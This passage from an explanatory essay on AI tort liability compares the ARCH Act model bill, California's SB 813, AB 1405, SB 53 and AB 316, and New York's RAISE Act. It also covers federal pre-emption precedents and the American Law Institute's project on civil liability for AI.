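The ARCH Act does not let a developer defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice, whereas in negligence law such evidence helps but does not decide the case. A safe harbour goes further than negligence law and protects a company that meets a defined standard. Haykel calls this the "carrot" because it offers immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Companies with immunity have less reason to hide what they find.

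California considered such a shield in SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. Private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models and applications, and certification would have given the developer an affirmative defence to some civil claims. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" in April 2025.

Newsom signed a different version on 9 September 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405. SB 813 now sets up a voluntary system in which state-approved Independent Verification Organizations assess AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the California State Senate's announcement. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a company to have an audit, but under one of them an audit can help mitigate liability. This is much weaker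 protection than the certification shield of 2025.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029 they must register before selling audits of compliance with state AI law, although an executive order of 18 September brought forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. A developer could show a jury a favourable report as evidence of care, but a plaintiff could use the same report if it identified a danger the developer never fixed.

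The difference between evidence and immunity matters when a developer learns of a danger after its audit. Suppose a developer passes an audit in March, and in June its engineers discover that a $1 million change would prevent $20 million of expected harm. If the audit gives complete immunity, the developer saves nothing in damages by making the change. If the audit only creates a presumption that the developer was careful, a victim can use the engineers' discovery to rebut it. A presumption therefore rewards audits without removing the reason to keep looking for problems. A legislature that prefers full immunity should at least end it when the developer learns of a serious danger that the audit missed.

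SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law gives injured people no right to sue, but they can use the published documents as evidence in a negligence case.

A large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so a victim could argue that the violation was negligence per se. She would have to show that the legislature meant the statute to prevent her kind of injury and that the violation caused the injury. A late incident report would seldom injure anyone, but failing to install a promised safeguard might. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

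| Law | Can injured people sue under it? | Does it supply evidence about care? | Does it shield developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316, in force | No, but it removes a defence from other suits | No | No |
| California SB 53, in force | No | Yes: safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | No | Yes, if the developer chooses to have an audit | An audit can help to mitigate liability |
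| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Yes: safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| ARCH Act, model bill | Yes, for catastrophic harm | Carelessness is irrelevant under the Act | No |

None of the enacted laws in the table gives victims a new claim. California and New York distinguish frontier developers from everyone else in their disclosure rules, but leave negligence and products liability to the courts.

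### What happens to ordinary tort claims

The ARCH Act expressly preserves claims for negligence, defective products and fraud, so the booking patient and the families of the 40 keep the only claims they have. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that, with federal legislation moving slowly, lawsuits are one of the main ways for victims to get redress in the near term. Gabriel Weil thinks preserving existing law is not enough. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

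California's AB 316 makes a smaller change that applies to every kind of developer, from the ten-person booking firm to the frontier developer. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that it covers any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but it keeps its other defences, such as denying that it was careless, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blaming another company.

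Congress could undo much of this through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but later proposals have revived the idea. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict. The bill Senate negotiators have been working on would override state AI laws more broadly.

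The wording of such a bill would determine whether people could still sue for negligence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient during heart surgery. A federal statute barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on medical devices. The Supreme Court held that this word included common-law duties, so the patient could not sue for negligence over a device the FDA had approved. A federal AI law that overrode state "requirements" for frontier models might have the same effect, although no federal agency approves those models before release.

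A federal statute may block some tort claims even if it contains a clause preserving them. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned a driver injured in a car without an airbag. The federal statute stated that compliance with its safety standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. But regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Supreme Court held that her claim that the car should have had an airbag conflicted with that decision. If a federal AI rule let developers choose between two kinds of monitoring, a developer could similarly argue that a jury may not find either choice negligent.

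In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), however, the Court allowed a musician who lost her arm after a drug injection to sue over the drug's warnings, even though the FDA had approved the label. The company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. Congress could avoid years of argument by stating whether its AI rules are a minimum or a complete standard, and by naming the tort claims they replace.

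The ARCH Act would be more exposed to pre-emption than ordinary negligence law because it is specifically about AI. If Congress overrode only AI-specific laws, the families of the 400 would have to prove carelessness, as the families of the 40 do. The Act is also vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it applies whenever anyone can use the model from within the state, even if all the victims live elsewhere. Limiting it to harm suffered by the state's residents or within its borders would make it much safer from that challenge.

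### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute is preparing guidance for states that leave these questions to their courts. In October 2024, its Council approved a project on civil liability for AI. The reporters, who write the drafts, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. According to the Institute's project page, the project aims to produce principles, based on existing tort doctrines, for assigning responsibility when AI systems cause harm. The participants include judges, scholars such as Choi, Sharkey and Abraham, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

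The Institute chose to write Principles instead of a Restatement because courts have decided so few AI cases. In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld describes the task as working out what existing law would require once properly adapted to AI. The Principles may be useful to judges but will carry less authority than a Restatement, which summarises rules that courts already apply. Both reporters have also criticised broad strict liability in their own work, so the project seems unlikely to recommend anything close to the ARCH Act.

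The reporters presented their second preliminary draft at a project meeting on 26 June 2026. According to the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026), the draft focuses the project on AI models and systems, whereas the earlier version dealt with computer algorithms. This should make it easier to write separate rules for the firm that trains a model and the firm that builds a system around it. The draft also considers whether AI is a product or a service, but does not yet define a defect. The Institute scheduled a meeting on a further draft for 30 October, and no draft becomes its official position until the members approve it.
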